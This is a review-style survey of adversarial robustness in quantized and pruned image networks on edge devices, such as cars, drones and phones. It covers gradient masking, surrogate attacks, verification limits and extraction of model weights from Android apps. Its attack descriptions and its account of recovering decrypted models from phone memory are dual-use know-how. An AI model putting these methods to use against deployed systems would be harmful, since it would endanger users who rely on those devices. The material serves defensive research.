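Rounding also makes robustness harder to measure. Rounded activations change in steps, so they don't provide a useful gradient for attacks or training. Adversarial examples may still lie close to the original input even when a gradient-based attack fails to find them, a problem called gradient masking.

Attackers can get around gradient masking. Someone who knows the weights can use the straight-through estimator, as developers do in quantization-aware training. Someone who can only query the network can try changes and keep those that help. Attackers can also prepare the attack on an unrounded surrogate network. If any of these methods does much better than a direct gradient attack at the same budget, masking probably explains the network's high accuracy under the direct attack.

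Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, compared 1- to 4-bit networks with full-precision ones. On CIFAR-10, a network with 1-bit weights and activations kept 66% accuracy under a many-step gradient attack with a budget of about 8/255, while the full-precision network kept 7%. SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs on randomly perturbed images, cut the 1-bit network's accuracy to 16% at the same budget.

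A second comparison showed where the masking came from. The ZOO attack nudges one input value up and down by a small amount h and estimates the slope as

(g(x + h) − g(x − h)) / 2h

where g is a score computed from the network's output. If the nudge crosses no rounding threshold, the two outputs are identical and the estimate is zero. If it does cross one, the estimate can be enormous. Against a network with 4-bit weights and activations, ZOO left 73% accuracy, while an attack that used the straight-through estimator left 5%. When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights, ZOO reduced every network to 0%, the same as at full precision. Rounding the activations was therefore what hid the gradient.

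Masking has also misled people who designed quantization as a defence. Lin and colleagues reproduced a method that passes activations through a smooth S-shaped function, tanh, before rounding them to 2 bits. With adversarial training, this network kept 71.0% accuracy under a white-box attack, compared with 50.5% for a full-precision one. Under an attack transferred from another network, it kept 61.6%, compared with 65.6%. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so the white-box result was misleading. When Lin and colleagues replaced tanh with a more common function, the 2-bit network kept 48.9% under the white-box attack and 59.4% under the transferred one, so both the sign of masking and the advantage disappeared.

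### Are 8-bit networks more robust?

Most products with quantized networks use at least 8 bits for activations, so results at 8 bits matter more in practice than those at 1 or 2. Early results looked reassuring. In *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues used a verification tool to find images around which a small full-precision network made no mistakes. They then tested the 8-bit version on all the altered images the tool had generated. For 98.6% to 99.7% of the original images, the 8-bit network classified every altered version correctly.

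This evidence is weaker than it looks because the team did not search for new alterations that would fool the 8-bit network. A more informative measure is how many of the alterations that had fooled the original network also fooled the 8-bit one. On CIFAR-10, about 90% did when the tool changed individual pixel values by the full range, but only about 52% did when it changed them in steps of 1/64 of the range. This fits the idea that rounding removes the effect of subtle changes but not of larger ones.

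*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) made a much broader comparison, with ten attacks on networks small enough for microcontrollers. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results, given as percent accuracy after each attack. Before any attack, the 32-bit network had 88.3% accuracy and the 8-bit network 87.5%.

| Attack | 32-bit, direct | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, transferred from 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
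| ZOO | 24.7 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| Square (small changes) | 6.1 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| Boundary | 7.7 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
| DeepFool | 6.6 | not run | 78.4 |
| AutoAttack | 7.1 | not run | 9.8 |

ZOO and Square both use the network's confidence scores. Square adds random square-shaped changes and keeps those that make the network more wrong. When run directly on the 8-bit network, ZOO had no effect and Square had very little. But the examples they produced on the 32-bit network did a lot of damage when transferred to the 8-bit one. Costa and Pinto recognized this as gradient masking. They also estimated the gradients and found that 88% of the entries were zero at 8 bits, compared with 70% at 32 bits.

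Boundary uses only the final label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step toward the original, keeping it misclassified. It was as effective at 8 bits as at 32 but needed larger changes. The largest change to any value averaged 0.08 of the range at 8 bits and 0.01 at 32. Costa and Pinto conclude that quantization increases the distance from a typical image to the decision boundary, the dividing line between classes. That may be true, but the search could also have stalled on the staircase before finding a smaller change. This experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

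DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Most of the examples that it and the Boundary attack produced on the 32-bit network failed to fool the 8-bit one. This is expected, because an example that barely crosses one network's boundary can easily miss the other's if rounding has shifted that boundary slightly. AutoAttack, whose changes were about twice as large as DeepFool's, reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. An attacker with the full-precision original therefore only needs to push examples modestly past its boundary to fool the 8-bit version too.

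### Attacking an 8-bit network through a surrogate

The attacker may not have the full-precision original. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can feed images into a device's sensor connection but see only the resulting labels. The researchers ran 50,000 CIFAR-10 images through an 8-bit network and trained a full-precision surrogate on the labels it produced. The surrogate agreed with the target on 82% to 84% of images. Because it does no rounding, it has ordinary gradients that an attacker can follow.

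The team then ran PGD on the surrogate at ε = 8/255 and presented 1,000 attacked images to the 8-bit network. Its accuracy fell 47.3 points, from 85.3% to 38.0%. In Costa and Pinto's tests, the best attack using confidence scores lowered accuracy by 19.7 points, and Boundary lowered it by 81. Boundary needs thousands of queries for every image, however, while the surrogate needs 50,000 only once. On the three microcontrollers that Huckelberry and colleagues timed, the surrogate's 50,000 queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours.

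This is good evidence that masking explains much of the apparent robustness of 8-bit networks, but the comparison with earlier attacks is rough because the earlier attacks used different perturbation sizes. One version of Square could change each value by only about 0.01 of the range, a third of what Huckelberry and colleagues allowed, while another made changes as large as 0.22. Costa and Pinto's comparison between direct and transferred Square examples is cleaner.

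Huckelberry and colleagues' attack was about equally effective against the 8-bit and full-precision networks, so the experiment does not show that 8-bit networks are easier to fool. The attack reduced the full-precision network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, a loss of 44.6 points. They argue that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware, because it did worse than existing attacks on the full-precision network, where Square reduced accuracy by 82.2 points. But it did better than the existing attacks at 8 bits only because they stopped working there, which is what masking would cause.

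The attacker in this experiment also had a considerable advantage, since the 50,000 queries came from the data used to train the target. The method worked less well on a second task, deciding whether a person is in the picture, where it reduced accuracy only from 86.1% to 73.4%. This may be because the surrogate was much less accurate than its target on that task. When Costa and Pinto transferred AutoAttack examples from the full-precision original, an 8-bit network of the same design kept just 2.2% accuracy.

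### Rain, noise and low contrast

A self-driving car or drone encounters poor images far more often than hostile ones. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) tested whether quantized networks classify poor images as well as the originals do. They rounded only the weights of DeiT-small, an image network similar in architecture to ViT, and tested it on ImageNet photographs with artificial corruption. The table shows accuracies in percent and averages the results for four severe corruptions: low contrast and three kinds of noise.

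| Weights | Clean images | Corrupted images | Corrupted images, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 79.9 | 34.0 | not reported |
| 4-bit | 78.9 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| 3-bit | 73.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| 2-bit | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At 4 bits, the network lost less than one point of accuracy on clean images and more than four points on images with one of four kinds of corruption. Low contrast reduced accuracy the most, by 5.6 points, from 39.5% to 33.8%. At 3 bits, the gap between clean and corrupted images became very large. These four corruptions were among the worst cases, so the average loss across all kinds would be smaller.

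The adapter in the last column is a small addition to the network's final layer. That layer normally multiplies a list of features u by a weight matrix W to get a score for each class. With the adapter, the scores become

z = Wu + (α/r) BAu

where A and B are two narrow matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α is a scaling constant. For DeiT-small, with 384 features, 1,000 classes and r = 64, the two matrices hold about 89,000 weights. They add 0.34 megabytes to a 26-megabyte network. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues froze everything else and trained the adapter on 5% of ImageNet's clean training images, without any corrupted ones. A manufacturer could send an update of this size to vehicles or drones over a slow connection.

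The adapter recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points of accuracy lost on low-contrast images, but only 0.3 to 0.4 of the roughly 4 points lost to each kind of noise. Some of its benefit may also be unrelated to quantization. On ResNet-50, rounding lowered accuracy by 0.15 points for one kind of noise and the adapter raised it by 7.4, to well above the full-precision network's accuracy. A fairer test would give the full-precision network an adapter too. ResNet-50's small loss also doesn't show that it tolerates 4-bit weights. Its file shrank only from 98 to 91 megabytes, so most of its weights kept their original precision.

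These corruptions were not designed to fool a particular network, so the results do not measure resistance to attack. Only the weights had low precision, so activation thresholds can't explain the results. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues think that rounding the weights distorts the features slightly, and that the distortion matters more when the image is already hard to classify.

### Why a proof may not survive quantization

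An adversarial example may exist even if every attack tried on a network fails. Formal verification aims to rule this out. For a given image, a verifier checks every change within ε and either proves that none alters the classification or produces one that does. Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a device running a quantized network does different arithmetic, so the proof may not apply to it.

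A robustness proof for the original network still holds after quantization only if the correct class's guaranteed lead is more than twice the largest possible shift in any score. Suppose a verifier proves that the correct class scores at least 0.2 higher than every other class for every permitted change to an image. If quantization can shift each score by up to 0.25, it could lower the correct class's score and raise another's, reducing the lead by up to 0.5 and causing a misclassification. *QEBVerif* (2022) computes bounds on these shifts for a range of inputs, which a developer could use to choose a safe bit width.

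In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) measured how often proofs fail in practice. They trained a network with 890 neurons to recognize handwritten digits and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. They then verified the exact and quantized versions on 244 images, allowing each pixel to change by at most one or two levels out of 255.

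At 9 and 10 bits, the quantized network was robust on the same share of images as the exact network, 91.4%. At 8 bits, it had adversarial examples for 7 images (2.9%) on which the exact network was provably robust, and at 6 bits for 61 images (25%). The quantized network probably misclassified most of these images even without an attack, since the number it classified correctly fell by 6 at 8 bits and by 52 at 6 bits. Robustness therefore fell by roughly as much as ordinary accuracy.

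More bits did not always make a network harder to fool on an individual image. One altered digit fooled the 9-bit and 7-bit networks but not the 8-bit or full-precision ones. A result at one precision therefore does not guarantee the same result at the next one up or down. Giacobbe and colleagues saw something similar in a small network that they had trained for 8 bits to balance a pole on a moving cart. It failed at 7 bits. At 9 and 10 bits it still got a perfect score, but its outputs could differ slightly from those of the 8-bit version.

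One solution is to verify the quantized network itself, but this takes far longer than verifying the exact network. Giacobbe and colleagues needed a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes per image at 8 bits, while a standard verifier handled most images for the exact network almost instantly. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, attribute this to rounding. An exact network usually computes a function made of flat pieces joined at bends, which suits efficient methods for linear problems. Rounding breaks those pieces into a huge number of tiny steps.

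Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard, while verifying one with exact arithmetic is NP-complete. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder in the worst case, although nobody has proved it. Better encodings made their verifier up to a thousand times faster than earlier ones, but it still handled only small networks. This is a practical problem for cars because, as they note, Tesla designed the third version of its Autopilot computer to run 8-bit networks.

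A developer could also look for a quantized network that provably behaves like the original. *CEG4N* (2022) picks the smallest bit widths that might work, then uses a verifier to check whether the two networks are equivalent. If the verifier finds an input on which they differ, the method adds that input to the cases that the next choice of bit widths must satisfy, and tries again. The check covers only the inputs that the developer specifies, and the verifier must be able to handle the network. An attacker can also exploit differences between the two versions by planting a backdoor that only quantization activates.

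### How the answer varies with precision and attack

There is little sign that reducing a network to 8 bits makes it easier or harder to fool. On AutoAttack examples transferred from the full-precision network, the 8-bit network had 9.8% accuracy, compared with 7.1% for the original. Under the surrogate attack, the 8-bit network had 38.0% accuracy and the original had 40.2%. 8-bit networks did much better when an attack relied on small differences in the network's output, or when its changes to the input were too small to remain effective at another precision. A manufacturer should assume that an 8-bit network is as easy to fool as the original.

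Results at 4 bits conflict. Lin and colleagues saw accuracy under the one-step attack fall from 39% to 19% on CIFAR-10, while Bernhard and colleagues saw it rise from 12% to 18% at about the same attack budget. The two teams used different networks and training methods, and a one-step attack is a poor test of robustness. Under many-step attacks, ordinary networks lose nearly all their accuracy even at full precision, so lower precision can't reduce it much further. The loss of accuracy on corrupted images is a clearer reason for caution at 4 bits. This uncertainty applies to FlashDrive, which uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations for most of its driving model.

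Precision could matter more for a network that already has some robustness. When Costa and Pinto quantized adversarially trained networks to 8 and 16 bits, every defence that had worked at full precision still worked. In the version without tanh, Lin and colleagues' adversarially trained 2-bit network lost 1.6 points of accuracy under the white-box attack, 6.1 under the transferred attack and 4.5 on clean inputs. Adversarial training seems to remain effective after rounding to 8 bits, but less so at 2 bits.

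None of these experiments tested adversarial patches. In Lin and colleagues' 3-bit test, rounding stopped helping once the pixel changes exceeded about 3/255. A patch can change pixels by any amount, so rounding seems unlikely to offer much protection against a printed sticker.

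## Do robust networks need more capacity than small devices have?

Adversarial training tends to require a larger network, but a manufacturer can train a large network in a data center and derive a smaller one from it to ship. The size of the network during training, its size on the device and the computation used for training are therefore separate requirements. The manufacturer pays for training once, but the size of the shipped network affects every device it sells.

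### Why robustness takes a more complex boundary

A network classifies a training image correctly if that single point falls on the right side of its decision boundary. To be robust, the network must also keep every permitted alteration of the image on that side.

A straight line may separate two classes of points on a sheet of paper even if it passes very close to some of them. With a perturbation budget of ε, each point becomes a square with sides of 2ε, and a robust boundary must avoid all the squares. If the straight line cuts through some of them, the boundary may have to bend, and more bends generally take more neurons. For a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, the square becomes a box in 150,528 dimensions.

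Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *Adversarial Pruning* to explain why robust networks are hard to prune: a network with fewer weights has more trouble keeping a complicated boundary. This is an intuition, not a proof, because a simple boundary can also avoid the boxes if the classes are far enough apart.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a related result about the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a change in the input can change the output. A low constant guarantees some robustness. For example, if the correct class's score leads by 1 and that lead can change by at most 2 per unit of change in the input, no input change smaller than 0.5 can change the answer.

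Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input and p the number of parameters. The law states that a network f that fits its training data very closely must have

Lip(f) ≥ c √(nd/p)

where c depends on how noisy the labels are and how closely the network fits them, and also absorbs some logarithmic terms. A network with about n parameters can usually fit n examples, but the formula then forces its Lipschitz constant up to around √d. Keeping the constant low takes about nd parameters, or d times as many. Cutting a network to a quarter of its parameters doubles the minimum.

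Bubeck and Sellke prove the law by counting functions. They first show that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits n partly random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², and rearranging that condition gives the law.

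The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits the training data more closely than it could by learning only the true pattern. The parameter values must not be enormous. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a low Lipschitz constant gives nearly the same output for almost all of them. This is true of points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, but it is hard to check for photographs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and gets a weaker minimum of √(n/p) for the Lipschitz constant, so around n parameters might be enough for some data. The original theorem applies to squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a later extension to the losses that classifiers normally use.

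The law also applies to compressed networks. For a pruned network, the number of nonzero weights replaces p, up to a logarithmic factor. For a distilled network, p is the size of the student, and Bubeck and Sellke show that even a very large teacher improves the bound only slightly.

They also estimated how large real networks would have to be, but called the estimate highly speculative. The standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, but the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If they vary in 15 to 150 ways, the law suggests that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as robustly trained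 networks had in 2021. At 4 bits each, they would take up 5 to 50 GB.

These estimates go well beyond what the theorem proves. The law concerns the network's steepest slope anywhere and its fit to the training data, while robust accuracy is measured by correct answers on new images. The law also does not apply if a developer stops training before the network starts to fit the noise.

### Training a large network while pruning it

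Ye and colleagues tested whether a small network could inherit robustness from a large one. Their method prunes the large network during adversarial training. It keeps the full weights θ, a sparse copy z that obeys the size limit, and a list of multipliers u that tracks how far apart the two have been. Each round has four steps:

1. Attack a batch of images with PGD, using the current weights θ.
2. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images plus a penalty, (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖², which pulls θ toward the sparse copy. The constant ρ sets the strength of the pull.
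3. Project onto the sparse set by computing θ + u, keeping the largest entries and setting the rest to zero. The result is the new z. When pruning filters, the method keeps those with the largest sum of squares.
4. Add θ − z to the multipliers u.

Suppose a weight is 0.3 in θ and zero in the sparse copy. Its multiplier rises from 0 to 0.3, so in the next round the penalty pulls the weight toward −0.3 rather than zero. An unimportant weight soon shrinks. If the network needs the weight to resist attacks, the training loss keeps it from shrinking and its multiplier keeps growing. Eventually θ + u may be large enough for the weight to replace another one in the sparse copy, so the attacks influence which weights survive.

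Ye and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, using a 40-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the pixel range. Their smallest network had about 13,000 weights, with two filters in its first layer. A network four times as wide had about 200,000 weights. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, ordinary training | 98.25 | 0.00 |
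| Smallest, adversarial training | 11.35 | 11.35 |
| Four times as wide, adversarial training | 98.15 | 91.38 |
| Pruned to smallest from 4 times the width | 96.22 | 89.41 |
| Pruned to smallest from 8 times the width | 97.31 | 92.16 |
| Pruned to smallest from 16 times the width | 96.19 | 87.79 |

Adversarial training made the smallest network useless. Its accuracy was 11.35%, exactly the share of test images that show the digit 1, so it was almost certainly answering "1" every time. Pruning a network four times as wide down to the same size and layout produced one that was nearly as robust as the wider network. Starting from an even wider network helped at first, but the network pruned from 16 times the width did worse than the other two pruned networks.

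The smallest network had enough capacity for adversarial training, because the pruned network had the same capacity and reached 89% robust accuracy. Ye and colleagues blamed a lack of capacity, but the obstacle must have been finding the right weights. Their follow-up supports this. They trained the smallest network from scratch with seven ways of choosing the starting weights and three optimizers, running each combination ten times. Nineteen of the 21 combinations failed every time. Another succeeded once, and its averages of 19.68% clean and 19.02% robust accuracy imply that the successful run reached about 95% and 88%. The last combination averaged 78.86% and 70.47%, so most of its runs must have succeeded.

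The pruned network also had far fewer weights than the million or more in Bubeck and Sellke's rough estimate for this task. The estimate therefore looks like a poor guide to the smallest workable size, though the result does not contradict their theorem, which sets no limit on test accuracy.

### Size during training and size on the device

Classifying handwritten digits is an easy task, and the benefit was much smaller on CIFAR-10. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for ResNets of different widths under a ten-step attack at ε = 8/255. Widths are multiples of the smallest network's. Where the two widths match, Ye and colleagues trained the network at that size without pruning.

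| Width during training | Final width 1 | Final width 2 | Final width 4 | Final width 8 | Final width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | | | | |
| 2 | 37.9 | 42.5 | | | |
| 4 | 37.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 | | |
| 8 | 38.0 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 47.3 | |
| 16 | 38.0 | 42.9 | 47.2 | 48.0 | 49.3 |

The size of the network on the device matters even when the manufacturer can train a network of any size. Training the smallest device network at twice its final width and then pruning it raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points, and training at greater widths added almost nothing. Its clean accuracy rose from 57% to about 64%. A larger final network helped much more. Among networks that started at width 16, robust accuracy rose from 38.0% at the smallest final size to 49.3% without pruning, and clean accuracy rose from 64% to 83%.

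The table also shows that, for the smallest device network, training at width 2 gives nearly the same result as training at width 16, with far less arithmetic. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so training at width 2 takes about four times as much arithmetic per image as training at width 1, while width 16 takes roughly 256 times as much.

The developer can also finish adversarial training first, then prune and retrain. Pruning this way from width 2 to width 1 gave 38.1% robust accuracy, about the same as pruning during training. From width 16 to width 1, it gave 36.2%, compared with 38.0% for pruning during training. Without retraining, almost every pruned network fell to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

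### Later pruning methods

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, combined pruning and quantization in a single adversarial training problem. They write each layer's weight matrix as

W = UV + C

and limit the total number of nonzero entries in U, V and C. This lets the method store a layer as a product of sparse matrices, a sparse set of individual weights, or a mixture of the two. For the 8-bit version, each matrix may contain at most 2⁸ different nonzero values, which the method chooses during training and does not have to space evenly.

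Gui and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that trains the network adversarially, removes the smallest weights and then retrains it adversarially. They tested a ResNet with 21 million weights on CIFAR-10, using attacks at ε = 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Weights kept | Simple sequence | Joint method, 32-bit | Joint method, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
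| 0.5% | 73.0 / 45.7 | 75.7 / 48.8 | 74.9 / 48.1 |
| 0.1% | 55.1 / 34.0 | 56.8 / 36.1 | 55.9 / 35.3 |

The joint method's robust accuracy is two or three points higher, and using 8 bits lowers it by less than one point. Keeping 0.5% of the weights leaves about 105,000, or 105 kilobytes at 8 bits. But that figure, like the sizes Gui and colleagues report, leaves out the positions of the nonzero weights. If the weights are scattered at random, recording each position takes about 9 bits, which more than doubles the file size. Ye and colleagues got the best robustness by removing individual weights and the worst by removing whole filters, which is the kind of pruning that suits ordinary hardware best.

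*Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports pruning robust CIFAR-10 networks by removing the smallest weights in 40 steps, with five passes of adversarial training over the data after each step. With 90% of the weights gone, the networks kept on average 93% of their original clean accuracy and 92.5% of their original robust accuracy. The retraining method mattered, because retraining with ordinary images preserved clean accuracy but let robust accuracy fall toward zero.

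Retraining on ordinary images can reduce robustness even without pruning. Sehwag and colleagues took a network that a verifier could prove robust on 51% of images and trained it on ordinary images for five passes, without removing any weights. Afterward, the verifier could prove robustness on only 6.5%. A company that buys a robust network and adapts it to its own product could lose robustness in the same way, and a test on ordinary images would not reveal the loss.

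Pruning a large network gained up to 3.8 points of robust accuracy and 10 points of clean accuracy over training a small one from scratch. Ye and colleagues found close to the same gains on CIFAR-10. Sehwag and colleagues later developed HYDRA, which uses the adversarial loss to learn an importance score for every weight and removes the weights with the lowest scores. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, HYDRA improved on Ye and colleagues' method in accuracy and robustness.

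Many of the published accuracies are probably too high. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, partly because some of the methods predate it. The other 17 were tested mainly with PGD, a weaker attack, in three cases with fewer than ten steps. These 17 include Ye and colleagues' method and Sehwag and colleagues' first one. Differences in accuracy between networks tested with the same attack are more trustworthy than the accuracies themselves, although a stronger attack could change the differences too. Piras and colleagues built a common benchmark to retest the pruned networks with stronger attacks.

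Without adversarial training, starting from a larger network is not always an advantage. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) pruned ordinary ResNets to 4.5 million parameters and tested them on out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data), in this case photographs of the same kinds of office objects from a different source. The network pruned from ResNet-18 averaged 66% accuracy, while the one pruned from the larger ResNet-152 averaged 20%. Pruning removed over 90% of ResNet-152's weights, compared with about 60% of ResNet-18's, and the training sets contained fewer than 3,000 images. Distilled networks with 11.2 million parameters did much better, generally matching or beating ordinary networks of the same size.

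### Robust distillation

Robust distillation, also called adversarial distillation, trains a small student network to imitate a robust teacher network on attacked images. In one version, AdaAD, the attack searches for the change to an image that makes the two networks' outputs differ most, and the student then learns to reduce that difference.

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) attributes this to transfer, meaning the share of the student's adversarial examples that also fool the teacher. It relates this share to accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. When the share is low, the student tends to overfit, likely because a teacher unaffected by the attack gives a nearly certain answer, which adds little information beyond the label. The paper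 proposes giving more weight to examples that transfer, which improved robustness in cases where a stronger teacher had not helped.

Another approach is to show the two networks different images. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) searches for one alteration that is hard for the student and another that helps the teacher guide it. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.72 points over strong earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The test is much better than those in the early pruning studies, but the improvement is small, and recent methods no longer seem to be closing the gap between small and large networks quickly.

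Manufacturers also need networks of several sizes because their products use different chips. *ProARD* (2025) produces a range of robust student networks for hardware from graphics cards to phones.

### How robustness grows with size and computation

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image networks with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They measured attack success, the share of correctly classified images that a network got wrong after alteration, and fitted this line:

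attack success (%) = 141.2 − 13.4 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore goes with a fall of 13.4 points. The line gives 42% for a network with 25.6 million parameters, the size of ResNet-50, and 21% for one with a billion. Individual networks vary a lot around it. ResNet-50 was close to 50%, while the largest version of DINOv2, with 1.1 billion parameters, was at 10.3%.

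The larger networks had usually trained on more images too. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a fall of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with a fall of only 0.5. The networks also differed in architecture, training method and data quality, so the difference may not be due entirely to size.

The attacks in this study were random changes in color and brightness, geometric masks, manipulated objects, artistic styles, and natural corruptions such as noise and blur. None of them used the network's gradient to search for the worst change. The result is good evidence that larger networks cope better with poor or unusual images, which matters for a camera in the rain, but little evidence of how they would cope with a capable attacker. In Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, making an ordinary ResNet 16 times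 as wide raised its clean accuracy from 84% to 95%, while its robust accuracy under PGD stayed at 0.00%.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) measured how much more training computation improves the accuracy of adversarially trained networks in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the amount of data. The best accuracy under AutoAttack at each level of computation grew roughly as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies accuracy by about 1.02, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Ordinary training gains much more from added computation. A single long adversarial training run on a large network already took more than 16 days on four data center chips.

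This curve describes particular training methods, and higher scores are possible. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.1% on a benchmark where other teams had already reported 71%, and the best result has since risen to 75.3%. Debenedetti and colleagues also could not fully reproduce earlier work. They got 59.9% with one published recipe, for which the original team had reported 63.6%. They tested only small images.

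Larger models may need less adversarial training relative to their size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed data on the adversarial training of text classifiers and found that the computation needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much, a smaller increase than in the computation for its original training. Nobody has shown that image networks follow the same pattern.

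More training data could be a better option, since it doesn't enlarge the network on the device. Debenedetti and colleagues added a million computer-generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and found that robustness then improved considerably faster as computation increased. Network size also mattered more with the extra images, so a small network on a device may benefit less than a large one.

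## What does an attacker gain when the model ships inside the device?

A company that runs its network on a server can log every query, limit how many each account sends and block accounts whose queries look like an attack. Someone who buys a device can query its network in private, as often as the hardware allows. In Eslami Abyane and Hemmati's *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, an 8-bit version of MobileNetV2 classified 3,000 images in 96 seconds on an HTC U11 phone. At that rate, the phone could answer 2.7 million queries a day, and the 50,000 queries in Huckelberry and colleagues' surrogate attack would take 27 minutes.

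The device's owner also has physical access to the weights, which are stored in the app or the firmware (the software built into the device) and loaded into memory when the network runs. An attacker who obtains them can compute exact gradients, which turns a black-box attack into a white-box one. If the weights stay hidden, the attacker can still measure how long the chip takes or how much power it draws, which can reveal some of the network's structure.

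Manufacturers normally install the same weights on every unit of a product, so an attacker can develop a pattern on one device and use it against all the others. Users of a server also share one model, but the operator can replace it for everyone at once, while each device stays vulnerable until it receives an update.

### Reading the model from an app

Phones are the best-documented case because researchers can download apps in bulk. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Of the 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone, 602 did not encrypt any of their models, so anyone could copy them by downloading and unpacking the app. On Google Play alone, 131 of 178 such apps left their models unencrypted. Many apps contained several models, and 4,254 of the 6,522 models had no encryption.

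Encryption offers limited protection because an app usually has to decrypt its model to use it. Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phones and searched the phones' memory for decrypted models. They tried 82 apps and got the machine learning feature to run in 29; some of the others required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, and 347 apps use these 18 models. Their method was deliberately simple, so a skilled attacker could probably recover more. However, they chose many of the apps for their popular models, so 18 out of 29 is not a reliable estimate for apps with encrypted models in general.

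Some of these models control access to money or personal records. Liveness detection, which checks that the camera is seeing a real person rather than a photograph, appeared in 872 of the 1,468 apps. One liveness model was in 81 apps, so a method of fooling it might work on all of them. Sun and colleagues did not try to fool the models they extracted, but they found signs that people already steal them. In 60 cases, apps from different companies used the same model license, and one license appeared in the apps of 12 companies.

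Newer counts suggest that the problem persists. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed about 210,000 Android apps and extracted 48.8% of all models from the app files, or 33.8% when each distinct model was counted once. The first figure is lower than the 65% of models that Sun and colleagues found unencrypted, which could mean that protection has improved, or only that the two samples differ. Neither survey covers cars or drones, whose software does not come from an app store.

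### From a copied file to a working attack

An attacker who copies a model file from a phone usually has to rebuild part of the model before computing gradients. Formats such as TensorFlow Lite usually store only what the network needs to produce an answer and leave out the backward pass, which computes gradients. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool called REOM that converted 92.6% of 244 real TensorFlow Lite models into a format that supports gradients. PGD then succeeded 89.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for ordinary black-box attacks.

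A stronger black-box attack, such as the OPS transfer attack that Wang and colleagues tested, would probably have narrowed the gap. Even so, a company that tests its phone model only with black-box attacks may badly underestimate the risk. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* recommends that developers use white-box attacks instead.

Gradients also save the attacker time. Using a data center graphics card, Eslami Abyane and Hemmati altered 3,000 images in 1.6 to 5.6 minutes with gradient-based attacks. The Boundary attack, which uses only the model's output labels, took 1 to 7.5 hours.

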